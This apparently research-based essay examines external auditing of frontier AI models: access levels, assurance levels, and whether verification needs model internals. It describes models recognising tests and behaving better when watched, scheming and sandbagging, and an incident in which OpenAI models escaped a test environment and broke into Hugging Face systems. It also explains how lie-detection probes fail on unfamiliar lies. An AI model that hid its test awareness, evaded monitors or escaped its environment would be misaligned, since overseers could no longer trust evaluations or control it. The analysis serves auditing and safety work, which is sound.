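# Auditing access to AI models: approved auditors, licences, and checks on the auditors themselves

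## What an AI audit is and what an auditor can be allowed to see

An AI audit is an outside check on a company that builds AI models. The auditor compares the company's claims about a model, or its safety and security practices, with a standard such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading companies keep secret the inner workings of their strongest models and most records of how they made them. Anyone can question these models and read their answers, but some claims need more evidence than that. An auditor can check those claims only if the company shares some of what it normally withholds.

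The public has to rely on an AI auditor's word because it cannot see the evidence itself. The developer (the company that builds the model) has to trust the auditor with things that could do harm if they leaked, such as a copy of the model or a description of the ways around its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty authors for a new auditing profession, calls for access "deep enough to assure auditors and other stakeholders, secure enough to reassure auditees". These two aims conflict because seeing more usually makes an auditor's verdict more valuable but would also make a leak worse.

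### Audits and other kinds of testing

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to non-public information. This work consists of verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training), and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing something (such as how well a model writes malicious software). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more loosely, for any structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet set criteria. Under their stricter definition, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted a few recent reviews as early examples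 of its weakest grade.

A developer's own testers have the best access, since they can look at anything. But the developer has a conflict of interest, because it both decides whether the product is safe and earns money when it ships. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

In commissioned testing, a developer hires outsiders under a private contract, usually shortly before a release. The developer can still influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. Payment alone does not distinguish this from an audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, evaluators with other significant business with those companies, and any reward that depends on the findings, which a flat fee does not.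 The letter also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, which is probably a better way to tell the two apart. Commissioned testing gradually becomes an audit as the outsider gains control over the questions, the evidence and the report.

The developer cannot tell public researchers what to write, as it can its own staff, but they can study only what it has released to the public. They cannot examine a model that the developer uses only in-house, or a version with fewer safeguards that it supplies to selected customers.

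### What is inside a model

A language model generates text through a long calculation. The software cuts the existing text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The result is a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

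The weights are the numbers that this calculation multiplies by, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters. Activations are the intermediate values at each layer. They differ with every input and contain traces of what the model has inferred from the text, such as the writer's political leaning.

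A gradient measures how much an output would change if someone changed a weight, or an input, very slightly. Training runs on gradients. If $L$ is a measure of the model's error and $w$ is one weight, each step of training replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and the error tends to fall. An auditor can turn the same tool on the input: hold the weights still and compute which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. (Words come in whole units and pixels do not, so for text this takes some workarounds.)

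Training lasts weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller sets of examples to teach it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. A developer therefore holds many versions of what customers think of as one model, often including a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and so has an interest in wider access, argues that some of the most severe risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

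### Five kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sorted the access a developer can grant an auditor into five kinds. They used three old terms from software testing, black-box, grey-box and white-box, and added two of their own.

Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. The auditor can use it to check whether the model writes working attack code when asked in any of 2,000 specific ways, but those tests don't show whether some other wording would succeed. Testing can reveal a failure, but there are far too many possible inputs to prove that none exists without further assumptions. It can also miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that switches on bad behaviour, because the model behaves well for an auditor who never types the trigger.

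With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, usually the probabilities behind each output. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. An auditor who can only sample outputs would need hundreds of thousands of queries to estimate that rate, but one who can see log probabilities can calculate it in a single pass by adding them up over the answer's tokens. This works for an exact string of words, but much less well for estimating how often the model gives any harmful answer. An auditor with only the probabilities also can't tell where in the network the answer comes from, and lacks the gradients to search efficiently for prompts that trigger it.

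De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on a model's internals through an interface, but not copy the weights. To test whether safety training removed a dangerous skill or only hid it, the auditor can fine-tune the model on a small number of harmful examples. A handful of examples is too little to teach a complicated skill from scratch, so if the skill returns quickly, that suggests the model had it all along. Casper and colleagues give another example, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for sycophancy in them. An auditor with access to the activations can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model will not treat the two differently, though a weak classifier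 would also fail, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. The interface alone does not show whether the model behind it is the one that customers use.

White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including the ability to copy the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, it differs from de facto white-box access only in allowing this copying, so the auditor gains no new method of analysis. But a copy on the auditor's own machines helps the auditor check whether the results hold when the developer cannot watch or interfere with the tests. Even with the full weights, the auditor cannot reliably learn what was in the training data or why the developer made its choices.

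Outside-the-box access covers the model's context, including source code, training data, documents, and the results of internal tests. An auditor with the training data can check whether it included illegal images. Researchers have found child-abuse material in widely used public datasets by inspecting them. Internal test reports can show what the developer knew before a release and how it responded. These materials alone cannot show how the finished model reacts to a new attack, because someone has to run the model to find out. Outside-the-box access is therefore separate from the four levels that run up to white-box access, and an auditor can have extensive access of one kind without any of the other.

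### Access levels and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It combines these into three Access Levels and matches the levels to the different meanings of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

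The first level, AL1, gives the auditor generous black-box access, including several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. The developer also shares basic facts such as the topics it excluded from the training data. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and a detailed description of how the developer ran its internal tests. AL3 adds activations, gradients and the filters themselves, plus full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where, for example, the decision to release depends on the result. In January 2026 it described AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers, but its authors knew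 of no case in which external evaluators had tried white-box access, as AL3 requires, on a closed model.

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The authors use that figure for AL1 and AL2 and allow more time for AL3. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which puts that evaluation below the lowest level regardless of what other access they had. The authors say that evaluators with up to three weeks can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

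A developer can only partly make up for limiting one kind of access by giving more of another. Log-probabilities can save an auditor some time, because each query yields a more precise estimate. But a thousand pages of documents are little use to an auditor with four days to read them, and even the complete training data and specification would not make a backdoor easy to find by querying alone.

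The terms for levels of model access don't have settled meanings. Charnock and colleagues take their three categories from Casper and colleagues, but they classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. Readers therefore learn very little from an auditor's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what that access included.

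The access given to outside auditors has changed quickly. As of January 2024, all the outside audits of leading proprietary models that Casper and colleagues knew of had been at the developer's invitation, and none had gone beyond black-box queries and some limited documentation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first real break from this to March 2026, when one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had six days on site and could not query the model involved. The heads of Anthropic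 and OpenAI then promised to give employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer for a period. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

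### AI Assurance Levels

Readers need more than a list of what the auditor saw to judge how far to believe the verdict. Financial auditors deal with this by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs (unrelated to the Access Levels above). The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

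The scale partly tracks "abstraction errors", in which somebody reads a true finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor might correctly establish that a company's flagship chatbot is under good control without examining an internal model that has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the finding may have been right at the time, but the developer has since loosened a filter or given the model a new tool.

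| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some logits, limited documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
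| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but it provides almost no information about the company's other models, and people in some professions would not call such an exercise an audit.

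An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly, for example by rerunning a sample of the developer's internal tests and checking that the audited model matches the one on sale. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues borrow accountants' distinction between error and fraud to describe what this level of audit can detect. It can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and, in the areas it examines, gaps between policy and practice, but it is much less likely to catch competent deception.

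AAL-3 drops the assumption of good faith for most purposes. The auditor continuously monitors major training runs and could notice a large one that the company had not disclosed. The auditing still relies on trust that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a rich and determined cheat, for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. It would still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in long-trusted cryptography.

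The January 2026 paper called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and the requirements it set for them help explain why. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor needs compute accounting, which is a record of how the company used all its computing power, complete enough to reveal any gap. This is hard to do well, and at the lower levels auditors will probably have to accept the company's figures. AAL-3 also requires cryptographic proof of how the developer trained each model. AAL-4 requires chips that can attest to what they are running, and inspectors who destroy samples to check for tampering. One relevant technology, a sealed computing environment in which neither side sees the other's secrets, had worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside production.

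The organisational demands are just as heavy. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must be able to inspect it. AAL-4 needs several teams with no shared dependencies, and probably government involvement. So for now Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

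The costs and dates in the table deserve some caution. The authors describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and they made both later dates conditional on significant investment starting soon. Several of them also work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The order of the levels seems more reliable than the numbers, and it helps place the pilots of late 2026. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2 but falls far short of AAL-3, which requires a commitment of several years and the right to examine any system, process or decision, whereas Apollo has a scope agreed in advance.

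## Does verification require access to model internals?

The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals (its weights, activations and gradients) is that they need it to check claims about the worst the model might do or about properties its users never see. No finite set of answers can establish such a claim, because the model may recognise a test and the developer may have prepared for it. Methods that use the internals give auditors further evidence.

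Casper and colleagues first made this case in full in 2024. Many earlier calls for AI audits had not specified what access the auditor would get, and companies had lobbied to limit it. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. How well Google's claim holds up depends a lot on what the auditor is trying to verify.

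### Averages, worst cases and hidden properties

To show that a model can write working attack code, an auditor needs only one example of it doing so. Claims about averages require more outputs, but still no access to the model's internals. To check whether a hiring tool favours men, the auditor submits many applications and compares the average scores of men and women. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, argues that black-box access to the finished model is in many cases more than enough. It compares this to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car behaves in a collision without an inspection of each part. It also rates black-box access above access to the training data or the training procedure alone, since the same data or procedure can produce very different models. The crash-test comparison holds as long as the model can't tell an audit from ordinary use.

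It is much harder to show that something almost never happens. Suppose an auditor draws $n$ requests at random from those that real users send, and the model handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after 10,000 safe answers the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million such requests daily could still fail about 300 times a day. This bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and that requests arrive at random, whereas an attacker will look for requests that cause failures.

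Some of the claims that safety researchers most want to check are of this harder kind. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) deals with "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
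- Strong evaluations and attacks by red teams suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the developer was using the model internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The first premise seems right, because an auditor can't check all of these by asking the model questions. But the list only partly supports the conclusion about internals. An auditor needs the training data and reward signals to find out what training rewarded, and logs of internal use to find out whether the model misbehaved there. Both are forms of outside-the-box access, and a complete copy of the weights would not provide them.

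### What a model's answers leave open

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing research institute AVERI, cites developers' own reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all generated remarks during evaluations that they might be in a test. These remarks matter mainly if models also behave differently when they detect a test.

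For at least one model, researchers could check whether believing it was being evaluated changed its behaviour without access to its internals. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages about being in an evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is fairly strong evidence that the belief affected the behaviour, because the researchers changed the belief directly. The tests were still useful, since the model took covert actions in 13% of cases even with the original passages left in. A tester would have found the problem but underestimated it.

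More capable models might hide more. A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model with probability $d$ if the model doesn't recognise the test, and suppose the model recognises it with probability $q$ and then behaves perfectly. The unsafe model passes with probability

$$q + (1-q)(1-d).$$

A safe model always passes. If $d$ is 0.9 and the model never recognises the test, an unsafe model passes 10% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by ten. If the probability $q$ that the model recognises the test is 0.5, an unsafe model passes 55% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Running more tests in the same style barely helps if the model recognises either all of them or none, because the multiplier cannot exceed $1/q$, which is 2 here.

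In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluations must account for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, or the results will stop being informative about deployment. They propose using game theory to examine the reasoning behind a claim of safety. A test would then count as evidence only to the extent that an unsafe model would struggle to pass it.

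Developers can cause the same problem even if the model is not deceptive. Casper and colleagues point out that a company that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while still reasoning in a biased way. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) applies this criticism to oversight as a whole, which it describes as built on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test".

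The second premise is still too strong. An auditor can lower $q$ without seeing any internals, by making tests more realistic or by studying what the model does in real use. If a developer prepares for known questions, the auditor can keep the questions secret or send them through an ordinary customer's account, though the account only helps once the model has been released. A finite sample still can't provide proof, but for many practical purposes a well-supported estimate is enough.

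Auditors can also avoid some of the need for access to internals by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, credits chain of thought with much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The paper also warns that competition may push developers towards designs without readable reasoning. If that happened, auditors who relied on the reasoning would lose their best way to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested, and the case for examining activations would be much stronger.

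### Testing only the finished model

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing only the final checkpoint is too late, because by then a misaligned model could already have deployed itself inside the company without permission or tried to corrupt the training of its successor. In Apollo's view, tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Charnock and colleagues likewise say that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

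The more technical version of this argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a schemer can escape detection in the final checkpoint only if (1) it avoids blatant misbehaviour while its developers have effective oversight, and (2) its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. A model that starts to scheme partway through training may not yet meet both conditions, so an auditor who examines earlier checkpoints might catch it.

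Apollo describes three ways to do this:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test intermediate versions of the model for tendencies such as seeking power, or behaving well only so that training will leave its goals alone.
- **Data inspections** cover the examples, practice environments and reward signals used in training. They can show whether the model schemed during training itself and got rewarded for it, which a separate test can't establish.
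- **Process reviews** cover what the developer saw go wrong during training and what it changed in response.

Process reviews can reveal a problem that someone who examined only the finished model, or even all of its training data, could miss. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on nicer-looking reasoning and carry on. Each such fix can be sensible, but enough of them in effect train the model to produce reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence.

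Apollo's argument depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. Apollo thinks this is likely but calls itself "very uncertain". If a model's scheming were undetectable from the start, earlier testing would fail too. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself.

Even if Apollo is right, this is mainly an argument for earlier and broader access. The simplest checkpoint evaluation needs no activations or gradients. The auditor sends the developer a fixed set of tests, the developer runs them on its own checkpoints, and the auditor reads the transcripts, including the written reasoning. Apollo prefers to run the tests itself so it can follow up on unexpected results, but it can also do this through an ordinary interface. Apollo's current pilot at OpenAI covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, so it addresses the complaint about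 timing more directly than the demand for internals.

### What internals add

Besides speeding up the search for harmful prompts, Casper and colleagues point out, internals permit attacks that have no black-box equivalent. In a latent-space attack, the auditor alters the activations directly instead of looking for a prompt that would produce the same change. A model that stays safe under this treatment has passed a harder test than any list of prompts, because the auditor can push it into states that no known prompt reaches. (A failure is harder to interpret, since perhaps no real prompt reaches that state either.)

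Deeper access also lets an auditor examine the parts of a system separately. A customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. If only the filter blocks the request, the model will answer anyone who gets around the filter.

The most direct evidence on evaluation awareness comes from Anthropic's own research, as Apollo Research reports it. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time. Tools that read the model's activations detected unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. A different tool, which translates activations into text, later showed signs of it 16% of the time when the model had not written about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more frequent. An auditor would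 need access to model internals to run that experiment.

These results support the third premise, but the 6.5% and 16% figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because there is no independent record of when a model suspected a test to check them against. The suppression experiment is more persuasive because it produced a change in behaviour that anyone could observe.

Comparisons of auditors with and without access to model internals give mixed results. In one auditing game, a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team with only black-box access did not. In another study, deception detectors that used internals did only slightly better than detectors without them.

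Access to internals also doesn't remove the problem of finite samples. Activations exist only for the inputs that someone runs, so an auditor who reads them for 10,000 prompts still has no direct evidence about the next one. The weights determine the model's response to every possible input, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to predict its behaviour in general. So the third premise is true as stated, since these methods add evidence, but it would be false if "verification" meant proof.

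### Measuring what access is worth

Until recently this debate had little data on how much a given amount of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, set out to measure it, and to compare access with two other things an auditor might ask for. Sarah Cen, one of the three, also co-wrote the defence of black-box audits quoted earlier. Their method has seven steps:

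1. Choose an audit task and the attribute $\psi$ that the auditor wants to know, such as the size of a model's bias.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error of the auditor's estimates.
3. Design a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes the information $S$ that the auditor can obtain and returns an estimate, $\hat\psi = h(S)$. The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer and test it on others.
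4. Decide which resources to vary and what amounts to try. One combination is written $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_k)$.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score at each combination, $P(r)$, so that a poor design doesn't look like a shortage of resources.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that give the same score.

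The level curves show how much extra data makes up for less access. If one curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", the auditor can substitute one for the other. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access, data and compute. The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. Higher levels add the raw scores or probabilities behind the output, then the activations of the hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the number of parameters in the probe, so it measures the complexity of the auditor's analysis, not the total hardware cost.

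| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers are tiny networks, trained on synthetic data, that take five numbers and give a yes-or-no prediction. The four language models have published weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

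**Fairness gaps.** One of the five input numbers marks which of two groups a person belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups,

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0]\,\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction and $a$ is the group. More access cut the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. This is roughly what one would expect. The gap is a fact about the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information, and the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

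**Substituted answers.** When the auditor submits a query, the simulated developer may return the model's response to a different input. The developer chooses a similar input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe has to distinguish genuine responses from substituted ones.

The score for this task and the next is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every response a suspicion score $s$, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one:

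$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{dishonest}} > s_{\text{honest}}).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0.98 does not mean the probe is right 98% of the time. If lies are rare, even a very good probe can flag more honest statements than lies.

The probe stayed at about 0.50 when it had only the yes-or-no prediction, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the total to about 0.69, which is well above chance but far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to internals.

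The chance-level result is less surprising than it sounds, because a bare "yes" is a plausible response to almost any query unless the auditor already knows the model, so this probe had nothing to compare the answer with. A real auditor might submit the same query through a customer's account and see whether the answers match. The simulated developer also used a fairly simple deception, handing over real activations for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think forging many layers of activations would be harder than flipping an answer, but they didn't test a developer who tried to forge them.

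The third task, detecting lies, is the closest to a frontier audit. It uses transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. In some of them, the model has hidden instructions to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had these instructions and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

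Access mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Adding that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 from 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached from 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

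The results behind these averages varied a lot between models. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. On Mistral, the probe also kept improving with access to deeper layers, and more data could make up for having no access to hidden layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In two of the new types, the model denied knowing something after the user stated a harmful purpose, or contradicted its own established description of itself. In a third, the model picked a different answer under similar pressure than it gave in neutral conditions. On this third type, the probes were no better than guessing (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral). They did best on it with output probabilities alone, and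 adding hidden layers made them slightly worse. Whenever the probes used hidden layers, extra training data also slightly lowered their average scores on new lies.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to the training lies. All of those lies followed an instruction to deceive, so a probe may have partly detected the instruction rather than the lying. This explanation fits the results on Llama, where performance dropped least on the one new type in which the model's instructions can also tell it to lie.

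### How far the measurements carry

Two of the three tasks use small synthetic classifiers, and it's unclear how much they say about models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The third uses real language models, but it covers one audit objective with benchmark data. The scores are also lower bounds on what the resources allow, since a better auditing method might get more out of the same access. (There is a bias in the other direction too. The level curves use the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than a typical run would be.)

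The access scale also stops at activations, which is a bigger limitation here. Goyal and colleagues did not give their simulated auditor gradients, the ability to fine-tune the model, or its training data. Casper and colleagues claim several advantages for deeper access that depend on these, such as stronger attacks and the recovery of skills that safety training has hidden. The finding that returns diminish after one hidden layer therefore applies to reading activations for lies, and only on some models, so it does not show that auditors never need deeper access.

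Still, the experiments count against the view that more access always makes a better audit. When the claim concerns an average, regulators could reasonably let a developer offer more queries instead of internals. This substitution works less well for detecting lies, but on average 30 times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer, although an auditor might struggle to collect 3,000 transcripts with reliable labels. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. Writing such rules requires knowing beforehand how much extra data or compute makes up for less access. Measuring that takes full access to the model and the correct answers, which a real auditor doesn't have, and the contrast between Gemma and Mistral suggests that measurements from one model may be wrong for the next.

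### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a different objection in its title, and discusses how to make the results useful now that AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. An auditor with every kind of access can still examine the wrong thing or draw a conclusion that the examination does not support.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly the claim is, what the test actually measured, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. Suppose an auditor uses one of the lie detectors described above, a probe with full access to a model's activations and an AUROC of 0.99, and reports no sign of lying during a month of use. The claim is that the model did not lie, but the researchers measured how well the probe separates honest answers from lies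 told on instruction about simple factual statements. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 on other lies, so the 0.99 is very weak evidence for the claim, even though the auditor had full access to the activations.

Access to people and premises can be just as inconclusive. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two sides agreed on seven questions before the on-site investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators got about as close to the evidence as outsiders do, but these terms limited what they could find and tell the public.

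The tools for reading internals are also immature. The probes' trouble with unfamiliar lies fits a wider pattern. Goyal and colleagues report that Liars' Bench, the source of that experiment's dataset, found that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly "even with perfect access", because there are no confirmed real-world cases to learn from.

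Because of these limits, internals are probably much more useful at present for finding faults than for certifying that a model has none. If a probe flags a suspicious pattern, the auditor can try to confirm the fault by finding a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour. That confirmation doesn't depend on the probe, so the probe's unreliability matters less. If the probe finds nothing, the auditor has only the probe's result to rely on.

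Even if the tools for studying model internals are poor, outside auditors need internal access to check claims that rely on those tools. Developers increasingly support their safety claims with evidence from internals, as Anthropic did when it suppressed evaluation awareness in its models and measured what changed. An auditor who can't repeat the analysis can't check such a claim or show that the tool behind it is faulty. Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

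## What can go wrong when an auditor has access

An auditor misuses access by using it for something other than the audit, such as selling a developer's secrets or breaking into a bank with an unfiltered model. Most of the harm an auditor can do does not require deliberate misuse. An honest auditor can store files carelessly, set up a test badly or approve a dangerous model. Auditors can cause at least five distinct harms, which affect different people and require different kinds of access.

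| Harm | Who suffers | Access required | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of the weights | The developer, and the public if someone misuses the copy | A copy of the weights, or enough internal data to rebuild them | No, poor security is enough |
| Trade secrets reach a rival | The developer | Code, documents, training details or conversations with staff | No, a careless remark is enough |
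| Harmful use of a model with its safeguards off | Whoever the auditor targets | Queries to an unprotected version | Yes |
| Accident during testing | Bystanders | Queries to a capable model, plus a route to the outside world | No |
| False assurance | Everyone who relies on the verdict | Any, and too little access makes it likelier | No, bias or dependence is enough |

A developer that admits only honest auditors and never lets the weights out has dealt with less than half of this list.

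### Weights and trade secrets

A developer can't undo the theft of its model's weights. Whoever has the stolen copy can train away the model's refusals, and the developer's later patches won't affect it. Even if the auditor is honest, a copy on its machines gives hackers a second place to break into, perhaps one with a much smaller security team.

Refusing to hand over the weights does not completely solve this. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious security risk, while other information from inside the model may allow someone to reconstruct them. The reason is ordinary algebra. Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a grid of weights $W$ to get a new list, $y = Wx$. Suppose $x$ has $n$ entries and an auditor records $x$ and $y$ for $n$ sufficiently different inputs. Writing the records side by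 side as two grids, $X$ and $Y$, the auditor can solve for the weights:

$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

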